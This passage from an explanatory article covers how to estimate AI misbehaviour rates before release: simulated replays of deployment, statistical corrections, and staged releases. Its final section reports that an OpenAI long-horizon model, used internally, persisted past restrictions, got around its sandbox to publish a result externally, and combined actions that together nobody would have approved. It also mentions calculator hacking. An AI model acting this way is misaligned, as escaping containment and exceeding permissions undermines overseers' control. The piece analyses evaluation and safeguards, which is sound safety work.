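The environment is harder to copy for agents, because each action depends on the state of files, servers and other people's work. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this model a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. A judge based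 on GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of those resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a good result, but a judge that can't tell two transcripts apart may miss differences that affect the agent. The recorded session is also less useful for simulating tools when the new model takes a different path from the old one. An instruction or a round of training is supposed to change the path, so the simulated tools may be more accurate for the old version than for the new one. In that case, comparing the versions wouldn't cancel the error.

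However realistic a simulation is, it can't reliably detect rare failures if its sample is too small. Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies for their audit of roughly 700,000 conversations to catch it with confidence, assuming the audit notices anything that happens at least ten times. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the lowest measurable rate for a behaviour as about 1 in 200,000 messages. If an office agent wiped a customer database once in ten million tasks, replaying a million tasks would probably miss it.

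Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones instead, but the estimates are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the replays to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer about 64% of the time.

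### How large a reduction has to be

As a working rule, a claimed reduction smaller than the simulator's known error is not yet evidence about real use, unless somebody has shown that the error is the same for both versions of the system.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were closer than that. Suppose that errors of this typical size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are independent between versions. If two versions were equally safe, the new one would then appear safer by at least a factor of two about 21% of the time, and by at least a factor of ten about 0.3% of the time.

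Errors that both versions share would cancel when the two are compared, so these figures may be too pessimistic. Williams and colleagues give simulated and real rates for the old and new models, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, which makes 27 changes to check. The simulated change was typically off by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 1.55 for the simulated rate of the new model alone, so the comparison cancelled only a little of the error. In about a quarter of the cases, the simulated change was off by a factor of roughly two or more.

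The table shows four of the changes, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Content and models | Simulated rate | Real rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 14.8 to 6.2 | 19.7 to 24.9 |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 7.3 to 1.3 | 5.5 to 5.0 |

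The simulated rate at least halved in only the last two of the 27 rows, and neither reduction appeared in real use. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and a rate as low as 1.3 per 100,000 depends on a handful of conversations. But these two cases are a strong reason not to assume that a simulated halving will carry over.

Errors of this kind could therefore easily produce a twofold difference like the one OpenAI reported in simulated Codex tasks, where GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex simulation may be more accurate than the ChatGPT one, because when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Before applying the halving to real use, a reader should look for the same check on both Astra and Sol.

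A tenfold reduction is much harder to explain as simulator error. If the simulator overstated it by a factor of four, the real reduction would still be 2.5-fold. But calculator hacking shows that a simulator can be off by more than a factor of ten for one behaviour, especially one that involves tools. Before relying on a tenfold claim, a team should measure the environment error for that behaviour on the old version, because an average over other behaviours won't reveal it.

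The office team's rate fell by a factor of 2.25 in the retest, but nobody has yet measured how well the team's sandbox tracks changes in the real rate. By this rule, the retest is evidence that the instruction works in the sandbox, but the forecast of 0.13% still has to be tested.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The company doesn't have to choose between cheap simulated runs and expensive real ones. If it runs some tasks both ways, it can use those pairs to measure the sandbox's error and correct the rest:

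estimated real rate = average simulated result over N tasks + average of (real result − simulated result) over n paired tasks

Prediction-powered inference combines simulated and real results to estimate the failure rate in real use. Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, provided that all the tasks are random draws from the real work.

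The agent's riskiest job is tidying up old records. The company copies 1,000 past requests for this job into the sandbox, and the agent fails 14% of them. The company also runs 100 other such requests both in the sandbox and for real, with a person approving the real changes. The agent fails 12 in the sandbox and 10 in real use, including 9 that it fails in both. The correction is 10% − 12%, or −2 points, so the estimated real failure rate is 14% minus 2 points, or 12%.

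The standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the 100 real requests alone, so the simulated runs improve precision about as much as 75 more real requests would. The gain depends on the sandbox failing on the same requests as the real agent, and the two disagreed on only 4 of the 100. If they had disagreed on 9, with 2 failures only in real use and 7 only in the sandbox, the standard error would have been 3.2 points, and the company would have had a more precise estimate without the sandbox.

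A method called control variates protects against this by giving the simulated results a weight, λ:

estimated real rate = real average + λ × (simulated average over N tasks − simulated average over the n pairs)

With λ = 1, this equals the first formula. The best λ depends on how strongly the paired results correlate, and it is zero when they are uncorrelated. In the example, the correlation is 0.8 and the best λ is about 0.67. Using it cuts the standard error to 1.9 points. With unlimited simulated runs, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, here 64%.

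Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm. They had trained the arm to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They ran 60 objects both for real and in simulation, averaging 100 simulated attempts per object to reduce noise, and added up to 700 objects in simulation only. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The method narrowed the width of the confidence interval for the arm's average score from 0.187 to 0.160, with over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach that width without simulation.

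In another set of trials, with a different control program, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulation saved nothing. Badithela and colleagues also warn that the usual control-variate interval can contain the true value less often than it should, because its variance is estimated from few pairs.

Driving simulators that rebuild recorded scenes can do much better. *Sim2Val* (2025) reports that, in one measurement at road intersections, 138 real samples paired with simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone, with a correlation of 0.995. An office sandbox is unlikely to come close, because it has to imitate people.

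*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for exact pairs. It trains a model to predict real results from simulations, records of older versions and data from other places, then corrects the predictions with real results held out of training. In driving and robot tests, this reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 38%. The office company could use its records of the old version this way, but it would still need real results from the new version for the correction, since a correction measured on the old version assumes that the sandbox distorts both versions equally.

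### Releasing in stages with a comparison group

A staged release is the safest source of those real results. The company gives the new version to a few customers chosen at random, keeps the old version for the others, and widens the release only if the new version does at least as well. A person keeps approving changes for both groups, without being told which version proposed them.

The comparison group has to run at the same time as the group that gets the change. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. Some of this variation came from changes that OpenAI made to the product's instructions after release. If the office company compared this month's new version with last month's old one, a change caused by the end of the tax year could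 be mistaken for an effect of the instruction.

Assigning versions at random by customer instead of by task keeps each customer from dealing with two versions of the agent. The analysis then has to allow for clustering by customer. Without that allowance, detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.13% with 80% power takes about 12,000 tasks per version, or about seven weeks at 500 tasks a day split evenly. A company that wants to check the results daily should plan a test that stays valid under repeated checks, such as the betting test described earlier.

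The failure rate after release also shows how far to trust the sandbox next time. If the new version fails in 0.13% of real tasks, the sandbox predicted the change well. If it fails in 0.2%, the instruction prevented a third of failures in real use but more than half in the sandbox, so the company should expect its next simulated gain to be smaller in real use.

Real use is an imperfect measure too. OpenAI points out that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, that users and tasks change, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. The same is true when the person approving the office agent's changes blocks a deletion. Releasing a system in stages limits the damage while a developer learns about such problems. OpenAI gave its Astra models a small internal release before letting more of its staff use them as coding agents.

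### OpenAI's long-running model

A limited release can also reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on hard problems for very long periods. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, it did things that the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying, and in one case it got around its sandbox to publish a result outside the company. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

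OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can stop it. The company reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Validating simulated results requires this kind of evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The check is sensible because a safeguard that fails on the incidents that prompted it isn't ready. But it is circular as evidence that the safeguards work in general, because their designers knew what had gone wrong, which made the incidents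 a selection set like the office team's ten scenarios.

Regression to the mean also makes the fix look more effective, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original action, so a team should replay each incident several times under both the old and the new safeguards. Holding some incidents back from the designers, or testing on new situations with the same underlying problem but different tools and goals, would make the replay less circular.

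Real use after access resumes is the better test. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions. By the rule of three, 300 clean sessions would still be consistent with a serious failure in 1 session out of 100, and 3,000 with 1 in 1,000. OpenAI also had no comparison group and changed the training, the monitoring and what users could see at the same time, so the clean record doesn't show which of the changes helped.
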